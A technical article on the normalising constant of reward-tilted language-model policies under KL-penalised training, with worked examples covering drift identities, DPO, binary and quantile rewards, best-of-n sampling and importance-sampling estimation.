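# Estimating the normalising constant of reward-tilted language models to measure drift from the base model

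## The normalising constant and how it relates to drift

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text from a very large body of writing. A later stage trains it to give answers that earn a high score, called the reward, and penalises it for moving away from the earlier model. This penalised training has an exact ideal solution, in which the earlier model's probability for each possible answer is multiplied by an exponential function of the reward, then divided by the number that makes the results sum to one. That number is the normalising constant, which physicists call the partition function. It depends on the earlier model, the reward and the strength of the penalty. Because it has exact mathematical relations to the distance between the earlier model and the ideal solution, it might be used to gauge how strongly training has selected for reward.

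Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, samples one, appends it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stop token. The resulting sequence is a response y, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of what follows treats the whole response as a single outcome and the language model as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. The base model, π0, is the policy before reward training; many papers call it the reference policy.

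The reward r(x,y) is a number assigned to a prompt x and a response y. It often comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that maximising the reward alone is a problem even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Learned rewards are also imperfect, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates the KL penalty by the risk that a policy exploits the reward model's errors.

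The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies q and p and a given prompt,

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y|x) log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because KL(q‖p) averages over responses from q while KL(p‖q) averages over responses from p. If q is the policy that training produced, then KL(q‖π0) is its drift from the base model. Drift is fairly easy to estimate by sampling responses from q, summing the token-by-token differences between the two models' log-probabilities, and averaging over the responses. Training code penalises the same sum. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the usual implementation applies the penalty at every token and gives the reward only at the end of the response.

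KL-penalised training seeks the policy q that maximises

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖π0),

where E_q denotes an average over responses from q and the coefficient β > 0 is the price of drift. It is convenient to work with the inverse, λ = 1/β, here called the tilt strength. Notation varies between papers, and some of them write β for λ.

### The tilted policy and its constant

Fix one prompt and leave x out of the formulas. Multiplying the objective by λ does not move its maximum and gives

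λE_q[r] − KL(q‖π0) = Σ_y q(y) log [ π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / q(y) ].

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero yields log [q(y)/π0(y)] = λr(y) + C, with the same C for every response. Exponentiate, and q(y) is proportional to π0(y) exp(λr(y)). Only one value of C makes these terms sum to one, namely C = −log Z(λ), where

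Z(λ) = Σ_y π0(y) exp(λr(y)) = E_π0[exp(λr)].

The ideal solution is therefore the tilted policy

πλ(y) = π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ).

At λ = 0, the tilted model is the same as the base model. As λ grows, probability moves towards high-reward responses, and in the limit it is all on the highest-reward responses that the base model can produce. A response with zero probability under π0 has zero probability at every λ.

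Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use a small example that is handy for checking formulas. There are three possible outcomes, say A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their rewards are the logarithms of 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9. Adding log 9 to all three makes the arithmetic easier, for reasons that will matter later, and turns the rewards into log 6, 0 and log 2. At λ = 1 the exponential factors are then 6, 1 and 2, so

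Z(1) = 0.2·6 + 0.3·1 + 0.5·2 = 2.5,

and the tilted policy assigns 1.2/2.5 = 0.48 to A, 0.12 to B and 0.40 to C. Response A, the best, has more than doubled its share.

Nobody can compute this sum for an actual language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a probability from the base model and a score from the reward model. The base model avoids this problem by normalising over the vocabulary one token at a time. The reward generally allows no such shortcut, because it applies to the finished response. However, Z is an average over base-model responses, so one can try to estimate it by sampling.

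Each prompt has its own Z. Training averages the objective over many prompts, but the best distribution of responses to one prompt does not depend on the best distribution for another, so the derivation above applies to each separately. If a second prompt has the same rewards but the base model gives A probability 0.5 and C probability 0.2, then Z(1) is 3.7 instead of 2.5. Drift over a set of prompts is the average of the drifts on each, so the matching quantity is the average of log Z across prompts, not the logarithm of the average Z, which is generally larger.

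None of this guarantees that training reaches the tilted policy. Zhao describes the result as an idealised calculation that practical algorithms only approximate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice, samples responses, scores them and adjusts the network's weights in small steps. It can miss the tilted policy because training can stop early and the same weights have to serve all prompts. Theoretical work often ignores this gap. For instance, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, make the simplifying assumption that training yields an exact tilt. To measure what training has done to a model, one has to distinguish q from πλ.

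### Four identities

Most of the theory concerns the log-constant ψ(λ) = log Z(λ). Its derivative is

ψ′(λ) = Z′(λ)/Z(λ) = Σ_y r(y) π0(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ) = E_πλ[r],

the average reward under the tilted policy. Since Z(0) = 1 and hence ψ(0) = 0, adding up this average reward from zero to λ recovers ψ(λ), which is the basis of an estimation method known as thermodynamic integration.

Differentiating once more requires the rate at which the tilted probabilities change. Taking the derivative of log πλ(y) = log π0(y) + λr(y) − ψ(λ) shows that πλ(y) changes at the rate πλ(y)·(r(y) − ψ′(λ)). Therefore

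ψ″(λ) = Σ_y r(y) πλ(y) (r(y) − ψ′(λ)) = Var_πλ[r],

the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. A variance cannot be negative, so ψ is convex, and a stronger tilt never lowers the average reward.

The three-response example is consistent with this. At λ = 1 the average reward is 0.48·log 6 + 0.40·log 2 = 1.137, and the variance is 0.440. Calculating the log-constant directly gives ψ(0.9) = 0.8048, ψ(1) = 0.9163 and ψ(1.1) = 1.0322. The slope between the outer two points is 1.137, which matches the average reward. The second difference divided by 0.1² is 0.439, which differs from the variance in the last digit because of the step width.

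A further identity holds for any policy q whatever, tilted or not. The definition of πλ implies π0(y) exp(λr(y)) = Z(λ) πλ(y). Substituting this into the rewritten objective splits the logarithm into ψ(λ) and a divergence, and rearranging gives

ψ(λ) = λE_q[r] − KL(q‖π0) + KL(q‖πλ).

Dandapanthula and colleagues use this step to prove that the tilted policy is the unique optimum. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so maximising the objective λE_q[r] − KL(q‖π0) is equivalent to minimising KL(q‖πλ), which is zero only at q = πλ. The maximum of the objective is therefore ψ(λ), and its value at any other policy q is lower by exactly KL(q‖πλ).

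To check this, suppose training on the three responses produced the policy q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which overshoots the tilted policy. Its average reward is 1.283, its drift is 0.396 and its divergence from π1 is 0.029. The identity gives 1.283 − 0.396 + 0.029 = 0.916, which is log 2.5. Any other policy on the three responses, including the base model, would give the same total.

Average reward and drift can both be measured from samples of the trained policy, without Z. Combining them with an estimate of ψ(λ) gives the distance from the trained policy to the ideal one. ψ(λ) alone contains no information about the trained policy, so it would still be 0.916 if training had never started.

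Choosing q = πλ in the same identity removes the last term and leaves the drift of the tilted policy:

KL(πλ‖π0) = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

In the example this is 1.137 − 0.916 = 0.221 nats. The direct sum, 0.48·log 2.4 + 0.12·log 0.4 + 0.40·log 0.8, also gives 0.221. The derivative of the right-hand side is λψ″(λ), so this drift grows with λ as long as the reward still varies. Computing the drift requires both the log-constant and the average reward under the tilted policy, so an estimate of the log-constant alone is not enough.

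The identities also explain why the tilted policies are a natural standard for comparison. A policy that drifts no further than πλ cannot have a higher average reward, since its value of λE_q[r] − KL(q‖π0) would then exceed the maximum. Varying λ therefore traces the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes as the target of many reinforcement-learning methods. Yang and colleagues add that if a policy drifts no further than πλ and its average reward is lower by ε, its divergence from πλ is at most λε. This follows from subtracting the any-policy identity for q from the one for πλ. If the trained policy and πλ instead have the same average reward, the same subtraction splits the trained policy's drift into the part that the reward required and a surplus.

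### Why the log-constant is not a distance

The log-constant ψ(λ) is not a distance from the base model, even though it is zero at λ = 0 and rises with λ in the example. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies each factor exp(λr), and therefore Z(λ), by exp(λc). These changes cancel in the tilted policy, so the policy stays the same while ψ(λ) increases by λc.

The example has already gone through such a change. With the rewards that Yang and colleagues chose, Z(1) is 5/18 and the log-constant is −1.281, which can't be a measure of drift because drift is never negative. Adding log 9 raises the log-constant to 0.916 but leaves the policy at (0.48, 0.12, 0.40) and its drift at 0.221 nats.

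This matters because reward models generally have no meaningful zero. Developers commonly fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y1 to y2 is a logistic function of the difference r(x,y1) − r(x,y2). The data then constrain only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately, as Zhao notes. Two reward models that fit the human judgements equally well could therefore give quite different values of log Z, and ranking prompts by raw log Z would partly rank them by their arbitrary offsets.

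The remedy is to subtract the average reward under the base model. Setting q = π0 in the any-policy identity makes the drift term vanish and gives

ψ(λ) − λE_π0[r] = KL(π0‖πλ).

An offset c now adds λc to both terms on the left, so it cancels. In the example the base model's average reward is 0.705, so the centred log-constant is 0.916 − 0.705 = 0.211. Computing KL(π0‖π1) directly from its definition also gives 0.211. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive a more general formula for the divergence between policies tilted by two different rewards. It reduces to this one when the first reward is zero everywhere.

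The centred log-constant is a true divergence, but in the opposite direction from drift. It averages over responses from the base model, whereas drift averages over responses from the tilted policy. The direction matters little for weak tilts, because both quantities are close to half of λ² times the variance of the reward. It matters more for strong tilts, as the same example shows when λ rises to 3.

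| Quantity | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy (A, B, C) | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0.480, 0.120, 0.400 | 0.909, 0.006, 0.084 |
| Log-constant ψ(λ) | 0 | 0.916 | 3.861 |
| Average reward ψ′(λ) | 0.705 | 1.137 | 1.688 |
| Variance of reward ψ″(λ) | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.111 |
| Drift of tilted policy, KL(πλ‖π0) | 0 | 0.221 | 1.203 |
| Centred log-constant, KL(π0‖πλ) | 0 | 0.211 | 1.746 |

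Any policy on these three responses can drift by at most log 5 = 1.609 nats, which happens when it always produces A, the response that the base model produces least often. The centred log-constant already exceeds this maximum at λ = 3, so it would be wrong to report it as drift. It keeps rising with λ because the tilted policy gives less and less probability to responses that the base model produces often.

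### Cancelling the constant, and reading it as a probability

Much of the practical work on preference training has tried to avoid Z altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that the constant is expensive to estimate even with a reward model in hand, and designed their method, DPO, so that it drops out. They solve the formula for the tilted policy for the reward:

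r(x,y) = β log [ πλ(y|x) / π0(y|x) ] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. In the three-response example, the rewards of A and C differ by log 6 − log 2 = log 3. Their log-ratios of tilted to base probability are log 2.4 and log 0.8, which also differ by log 3. DPO replaces πλ with the policy being trained and fits it to human comparisons using an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or an estimate of Z.

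A policy q trained in this way has an implicit reward, β log(q/π0), but the normalising constant of that reward cannot measure drift. At λ = 1/β it is the sum over responses y of π0(y)·q(y)/π0(y), which equals one for every prompt, however far the model has drifted. Rafailov and colleagues explain that rewards differing only by an offset per prompt are equivalent, and that DPO uses the one whose log normalising constant is zero. They also interpret β log Z, in reinforcement learning terms, as the "soft value" of the prompt under the base model. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, but without such a correction the gradient estimates used in training can be very noisy.

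Korbak and colleagues offer another interpretation, treating KL-penalised training as a form of Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence supplied by the reward, the tilted policy is the posterior, and Z is the marginal probability of the evidence. Their derivation requires rewards of zero or less, so that the exponential is a probability. The original rewards in the three-response example meet this condition. They correspond to a test that A passes with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 2/9. Z(1) = 5/18 is then the probability that a base-model response passes, and the tilted policy is the distribution of the responses that pass. Adding log 9 to each reward leaves the policy unchanged, but the factors become 6, 1 and 2, which are not all probabilities, so the interpretation no longer applies.

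In this picture, training is variational inference, which searches the available distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is too hard to calculate. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish two possible failures, a reward that defines a bad target and training that approximates a good target badly. Training maximises λE_q[r] − KL(q‖π0). For every policy q, this is a lower bound on the log of the normalising constant, and the gap is KL(q‖πλ). For the trained policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) from earlier, with rewards log 6, 0 and log 2, the bound is 0.887 and the true value is 0.916.

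## Rewards for which the constant is known exactly

Z(λ) is a sum over responses, but it depends only on how the rewards of base-model responses are distributed. If that distribution is known, Z can be calculated however many responses there are. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) identifies the sum as the moment generating function of the reward, for which textbooks list formulas for many common distributions. Scores from real reward models rarely follow a textbook distribution, but right-or-wrong rewards and rewards based on ranks do, so they can be used to check an estimator against exact values of Z.

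### Right-or-wrong rewards

Tasks in mathematics and programming often come with an automatic check that gives a correct response a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the sum has two terms:

Z(λ) = 1 − p + p·exp(λ).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the other quantities from it. The tilted policy succeeds with probability μ = p·exp(λ)/Z(λ), and its drift is

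KL(πλ‖π0) = μ log(μ/p) + (1−μ) log[(1−μ)/(1−p)].

For a hard prompt with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, λ is 10. Since exp(10) is about 22,026, Z is 0.99 + 220.26 = 221.25 and log Z is 5.399. The tilted policy succeeds 99.55% of the time, and its drift is 9.955 − 5.399 = 4.56 nats.

| Quantity, at p = 0.01 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of tilted policy | 0.600 | 0.9955 | above 0.9999 |
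| Log-constant ψ(λ) | 0.91 | 5.40 | 15.39 |
| Centred log-constant | 0.86 | 5.30 | 15.19 |
| Drift of tilted policy | 2.09 | 4.56 | 4.61 |

As λ grows, the tilted policy approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses, so its drift approaches an upper limit of log(1/p) = 4.61 nats. Doubling λ from 10 to 20 adds only 0.05 nats of drift but raises the log-constant by almost exactly 10, and centring does not stop this growth. Once the tilted policy is nearly always correct, the log-constant mostly reflects the chosen value of λ.

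The same β also produces different success rates on different prompts. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the base model already succeeds 90% of the time, no tilt is needed. Dymetman considers the target success rate easier to interpret than β, and suggests estimating p on a batch of base-model samples and then computing the β that gives the target.

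Replacing μ in the drift formula with the trained policy's success rate gives the required drift. This calculation uses two success rates and no estimate of Z. The surplus is the measured drift minus the required drift.

A toy experiment by Dymetman shows how a surplus can arise. The base model generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The policy in training can condition each token only on the one before it, so it cannot represent the tilted policy. As λ rose, its success rate approached 100%, but it achieved this by concentrating its probability on one of the correct sequences, three identical tokens, which received 97% at λ = 10 and 99.6% at λ = 100. Near-perfect success requires a drift of about log(1/0.35) = 1.05 nats.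 The three sequences of identical tokens have a combined base probability of about 0.18, so a policy concentrated on one of them has drifted by at least 1.7 nats. This collapse does not change the log-constant. Dymetman adds that gradient training can cause a collapse at large λ even when the policy can represent the tilted policy.

The formula for Z does not help with estimating p. Inserting the observed success rate into it is the same calculation as averaging exp(λr) over the samples. If p is 0.01, ten base-model samples will contain no correct response about 90% of the time, and the estimated log-constant is then 0 instead of 5.40. Estimating p to within 10%, and hence the log-constant to within about 0.1, takes roughly 10,000 samples. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes this plug-in estimate for use during training, but with the success rate of a recent version of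 the policy, so the resulting constant describes a tilt away from that version rather than from the original base model.

Changing the objective also changes the constant. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The ideal policy is still a tilt of the base model, but its strength is λk(1−μ)^(k−1), where μ is the ideal policy's own success rate, so one has to solve for μ before computing Z. With p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and k = 8, the solution is μ ≈ 0.35, and the log-constant falls from 5.40 to 0.42. At that success rate, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 97% of the time, so drifting further would gain little.

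### Quantile rewards

Most reward models return continuous scores whose distribution is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt. Matrenok and colleagues replace each score with its rank. The quantile reward of a response is the probability that a fresh base-model response to the same prompt scores no higher. A response with a quantile reward of 0.9 thus scores at least as well as 90% of what the base model produces. If the scores are continuous, 10% of base-model responses have a quantile below 0.1, 20% have one below 0.2, and so on, which means that the quantile reward is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt. Its constant is

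Z(λ) = ∫₀¹ exp(λu) du = [exp(λ) − 1]/λ = β[exp(1/β) − 1].

At β = 0.1 the log-constant is 7.697, the tilted policy has an average quantile of 0.900, and its drift is 1.303 nats.

Knowing Z makes it possible to train on single scored responses, whereas DPO needs pairs. The method of Matrenok and colleagues, QRPO, minimises the average square of

R(x,y) − β log Z − β log[q(y|x)/π0(y|x)],

where R is the quantile reward and q is the policy in training. This expression is zero for every response exactly when q is the tilted policy. Before training starts, the developer samples n reference responses per prompt from the base model and scores them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of reference responses that score no higher. The training responses can come from any source, and training needs no fresh samples.

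An update from the base model raises a response's probability only if the response's quantile exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.1, only the top 23% of base-model responses gain probability directly.

Ranking moves the estimation problem from Z to the quantile, and Matrenok and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the noise. For raw rewards they assume a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and derive a standard error for β log Z of

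(β/√n)·√[exp(σ²/β²) − 1].

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, n must be around exp(100), or more than 10^43, for this error to be small. The standard error of an estimated quantile u is √[u(1−u)/n], which is at most 0.16 with ten samples. Their comparison at n = 10 shows far more noise for raw rewards than for quantiles.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks because the first formula holds only if n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²), as its derivation states, and ten samples are far too few at β = 0.1. An estimate from ten samples depends almost entirely on the best of them, which on average lies 1.54σ above the mean. For σ = 1, the estimate of β log Z is near 1.3, with a spread of about 0.6, while the true value is 5. The estimate is therefore much too low, and it varies less than the formula implies.

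The comparison also uses the same β for both rewards, although β = 0.1 gives a drift of 50 nats for normal rewards with σ = 1 and only 1.3 nats for quantile rewards. Raising β to 0.62 reduces the drift for the raw reward to 1.3 nats as well. With a thousand samples, the estimate of log Z then has a standard error of about 0.11 nats. For a response at quantile 0.9, the error in the quantile is 0.09 nats after multiplication by λ = 10. The two approaches are therefore about equally noisy for normal rewards at equal drift, and most of the quantile reward's apparent advantage comes from its much smaller drift at the same β.

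QRPO nevertheless performed well as a training method. Matrenok and colleagues compared it with DPO, with REBEL, which fits differences in reward, and with SimPO, a preference method that normalises for length. They trained 225 models per method, starting from versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, the best Llama model trained with QRPO on the Magpie-Air dataset had a length-controlled win rate of 50.6%, against 49.2% for SimPO, 47.7% for DPO and 18.1% before training. On the UltraFeedback dataset, QRPO, SimPO and DPO reached 49.8%, 47.0% and 39.4% respectively. With Mistral, QRPO had almost no advantage. It scored 44.4% against SimPO's 44.0% on Magpie-Air, and tied with SimPO and DPO on UltraFeedback. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases passed, QRPO reached 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. *Apertus* (2025), the technical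 report on a family of open Swiss models, describes a larger application with ten reference responses per prompt. QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter model.

Good training results are weak evidence that the constant was accurate enough to measure drift. For the chat models, Matrenok and colleagues used values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003 and only one or three reference responses per prompt. With a single reference response, every estimated quantile is 0 or 1, so the quantiles are not uniformly distributed. This matters little to the loss, because β log Z is 0.993 at β = 0.001, and replacing β log Z with 1 would shift the regression target by less than 0.01. But the same replacement changes log Z by 6.9 nats, which is more than the tilted policy's entire drift of 5.9 nats.

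The *Apertus* models were also trained with a variant that divides β by the length of each response. Z then differs between responses to the same prompt, so it is no longer the normalising constant of a single distribution. The target probabilities still sum to one if a response's rank is unrelated to its length, but not in general.

### What ranks leave out

Ranking keeps the order of the responses but discards the size of the differences between their rewards. In the earlier three-response example, response A had a reward of log 6, and the tilted policy at λ = 1 gave it a probability of 0.48. If its reward were log 6,000, the tilted policy would give it a probability of 0.999. The quantile rewards, and any policy based on them, would not change, because A was already the best response. Ranking therefore limits how far a single extreme score can shift the policy, but it also means that slight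 and enormous improvements have the same effect if they produce the same order.

The constant loses the same information. At β = 0.1, the log-constant is 7.697 and the tilted policy's drift is 1.303 nats for every prompt and every reward model with continuous scores. Both values depend only on β, so they would be the same whether the reward model was sound or badly flawed.

They can still help to assess a trained policy. By the any-policy identity, KL(q‖πλ) is 7.697 minus ten times the policy's average quantile plus its drift. A policy with an average quantile of 0.85 and a drift of 2 nats would therefore be 1.20 nats from πλ. Reaching that average quantile requires only 0.90 nats of drift, which is the drift of the tilted policy with the same average, so the other 1.10 nats would be surplus.

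Ranks also work badly when the reward takes few values. With a right-or-wrong reward and p = 0.01, every wrong response has a quantile of 0.99 and every correct one has a quantile of 1. This difference is so small that the ideal policy at β = 0.1 raises the success rate only from 1% to 1.1%. The uniform formula gives a log-constant of 7.70 instead of the correct 9.90. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate formula for rewards with fewer than about ten values, which requires estimating the probability of each value.

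They also acknowledge that quantiles become less informative as the policy improves far beyond the base model. Once nearly all of the policy's responses beat every reference response, those responses all have an estimated quantile of 1. Replacing the base model with the latest policy and ranking again restores the differences between them, but the constant then refers to that policy rather than the original base model.

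### Best-of-n sampling

Ranks also explain a way of selecting for reward that involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are continuous, and let u be the quantile of a response. The best of n responses has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. Its quantile therefore has density n·u^(n−1), where the base model's has density 1, and

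KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log[n·u^(n−1)] du = log n − (n−1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n under this density.

For continuous scores, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy. The factor n·u^(n−1) equals exp[(n−1) log u] divided by 1/n, so the reward is log u, the tilt strength is n − 1 and Z is 1/n. At β = 0.1 this means best-of-11, with a log-constant of −2.40 and a drift of 1.49 nats. The plain quantile reward at the same β has a log-constant of +7.70 and a drift of 1.30 nats. Centring changes the log-constants to 7.60 for best-of-11 and 2.70 for the quantile reward, which puts them in the same order as the drifts but greatly exaggerates the difference. This happens because the centred log-constant is the opposite divergence, which averages over base-model responses. Many of these have low ranks, and the logarithm sends the lowest ranks towards minus infinity. Mroueh (2024),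 in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives n − 1 − log n as a bound on this divergence, which is also 7.60 at n = 11.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the drift of best-of-n sampling. Papers had long presented it as the exact drift, including papers that plot overoptimisation curves. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) credits a second group with the same result. The counterexample of Beirami and colleagues is a fair coin with rewards 0 and 1. The best of any number of tosses cannot drift from the base distribution by more than log 2 = 0.693 nats. At n = 10 the exact drift is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.403 and keeps growing with n.

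The formula fails when the n samples repeat one another, since choosing among identical responses has no effect. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true drift by at most 2n(n−1)δ. Long responses usually have tiny probabilities, so the formula is accurate for them at moderate n. For Gemma 9B with prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20. Tied rewards cause the same problem even when all the responses differ. For a right-or-wrong reward with p = 0.01, best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time and has a drift of 2.27 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91, which is above the ceiling of 4.61.

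Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability ε for the selected response:

(1−ε)^n·[log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n]·log{[1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε}.

For very small ε the estimator reduces to the usual formula, and for ten coin tosses it gives 0.687, close to the exact 0.685. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true drift, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. Its variance can be high when a rare response has the top reward, because ε then depends heavily on whether that response is among the n samples.

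With continuous scores, best-of-n has an average quantile of n/(n+1), which is also its win rate against the base model. It can be compared with the tilted policy for plain quantile rewards that has the same average quantile. The drift of that tilted policy is the minimum required to reach that average.

| n | Average quantile | Drift of best-of-n (nats) | Required drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
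| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 1.308 | 1.303 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.615 | 3.615 |

At n = 9 the surplus is about 0.006 nats, and it shrinks roughly as 1/(2n²). The policies themselves can also be close. Yang and colleagues simulated random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes and compared best-of-n with the optimal policy of the same drift. The divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

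Best-of-n is less efficient if the aim is a high average score. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of nine averages 1.485 standard deviations above the mean. A policy tilted by the scores themselves reaches the same average with a drift of 1.485²/2 = 1.10 nats. Best-of-9 still has a drift of 1.308 nats, so its surplus is now 0.21 nats instead of 0.006. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise shows in theory that best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate, but suboptimal for expected reward. Surplus drift therefore depends on the scale used to measure the reward.

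The choice of scale also affects any conversion from n to β. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as a tilt by raw scores and finds that the matching β is close to σ/√(2 log n) for large n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt. A fixed n therefore corresponds to a larger β on prompts whose scores vary more.

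## Estimating the constant from base-model samples: A*-PO and Kimi's training rule

When the distribution of rewards is unknown, the simplest way to estimate Z(λ) is to follow its definition. Sample N responses to the prompt from the base model, score them and compute

Ẑ = (1/N) Σ_i exp(λr(y_i)).

The logarithm of this average estimates the log-constant using only the base model and the reward. A*-PO, a training method from 2025, uses this estimator directly, while the training rule for the Kimi models replaces it with something simpler.

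### Bias and variance

Ẑ is correct on average for every N, but its logarithm is not. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of Z lowers it by more than an equally large overestimate raises it, and log Ẑ is too low on average. The spread of Ẑ depends on the constant at twice the tilt strength, because squaring exp(λr) gives exp(2λr):

Var(Ẑ)/Z(λ)² = [Z(2λ)/Z(λ)² − 1]/N.

When this relative variance is small, its square root is roughly the standard error of log Ẑ, and the bias is about minus half the relative variance. In the three-response example at λ = 1, Z(2) is 9.5 and Z(1)² is 6.25, so the relative variance is 0.52/N. With eight samples, the standard error is about 0.25 nats and the bias is about −0.03, while the true value of log Z is 0.916.

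The estimator does much worse on the earlier hard prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, where the relative variance is 98/N. With eight responses, none is correct about 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 instead of 5.40. If exactly one is correct, which happens 7.5% of the time, the estimate is 7.92. The estimate is always more than two nats from the true value. Its average is 0.61, so averaging over many prompts of this kind would give a stable answer that is almost 5 nats too low.

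Large overestimates are rare for any reward. Ẑ is positive and has mean Z, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds kZ with probability at most 1/k. The probability that the estimated log-constant is more than 3 nats too high is therefore at most 5%. No similar limit applies to underestimates.

### The number of samples

Importance sampling uses samples from one distribution to learn about another. Here the importance weight of a response y is πλ(y)/π0(y), and Ẑ/Z is the average weight of N base-model responses. A typical response from the tilted policy has a log-weight near KL(πλ‖π0), the policy's drift from the base model. Such responses contribute most of Z, but the base model produces them only about once in exp(KL) samples.

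Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a precise version of this for the estimator above. Let L be the drift of the tilted policy, and let s = λ√ψ″(λ) be the standard deviation of the log-weight under that policy. If N = exp(L + ks) for some k > 0, the average of |Ẑ/Z − 1| is at most exp(−ks/4) + 4/k. If N = exp(L − ks), the probability that Ẑ reaches (1 − δ)Z is at most exp(−ks/2) + 4/[(1−δ)k²]. Estimating Z therefore takes about exp(L) samples, up to a factor that depends on s.

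The number of samples needed for the estimate grows exponentially with the tilted policy's drift from the base model. A thousand samples per prompt are enough for a drift of roughly log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, but a drift of 20 nats requires about half a billion.

The variance implies a larger sample size than the law does. As an example, Chatterjee and Diaconis compare 100 tosses of a fair coin with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The second distribution is the first tilted towards a reward equal to the number of heads. The drift is 8.2 nats, so the law suggests about 3,700 samples, although s is 3.9 and the true requirement could easily differ by a factor of 50. Making the relative variance small would take more than 1.16^100, or 2.8 million, samples, because extremely rare outcomes dominate the variance but contribute little to Z. For the normally distributed rewards discussed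 earlier, the law likewise reduces the requirement from about exp(100) samples to around exp(50), or 5 × 10^21, which is still too many to draw.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives necessary and sufficient sample sizes from the χ²-divergence, which is the average of (weight − 1)² over base-model responses. For a tilted policy, this divergence equals Z(2λ)/Z(λ)² − 1, which also appears in the variance formula.

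Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. For this problem, Ẑ/Z converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the tilted policy, divided by N, tends to zero. With a right-or-wrong reward and a strong tilt, every correct response has a weight close to 1/p, so N must be much larger than 1/p. At N = 1/p, the sample contains no correct response about 37% of the time.

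*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives another lower limit on the sample size, which grows exponentially with the KL divergence. It adds that one can meet the limit by drawing more samples or by reducing the divergence through tempering, which splits a large change of distribution into smaller ones.

### Why the sample gives no warning

Collecting more responses whenever the standard error estimated from the same sample is large would not help on the hard prompt above. Eight wrong responses have identical factors, so their sample variance is zero, and so is the estimated standard error, even though the estimate is 5.40 nats too low.

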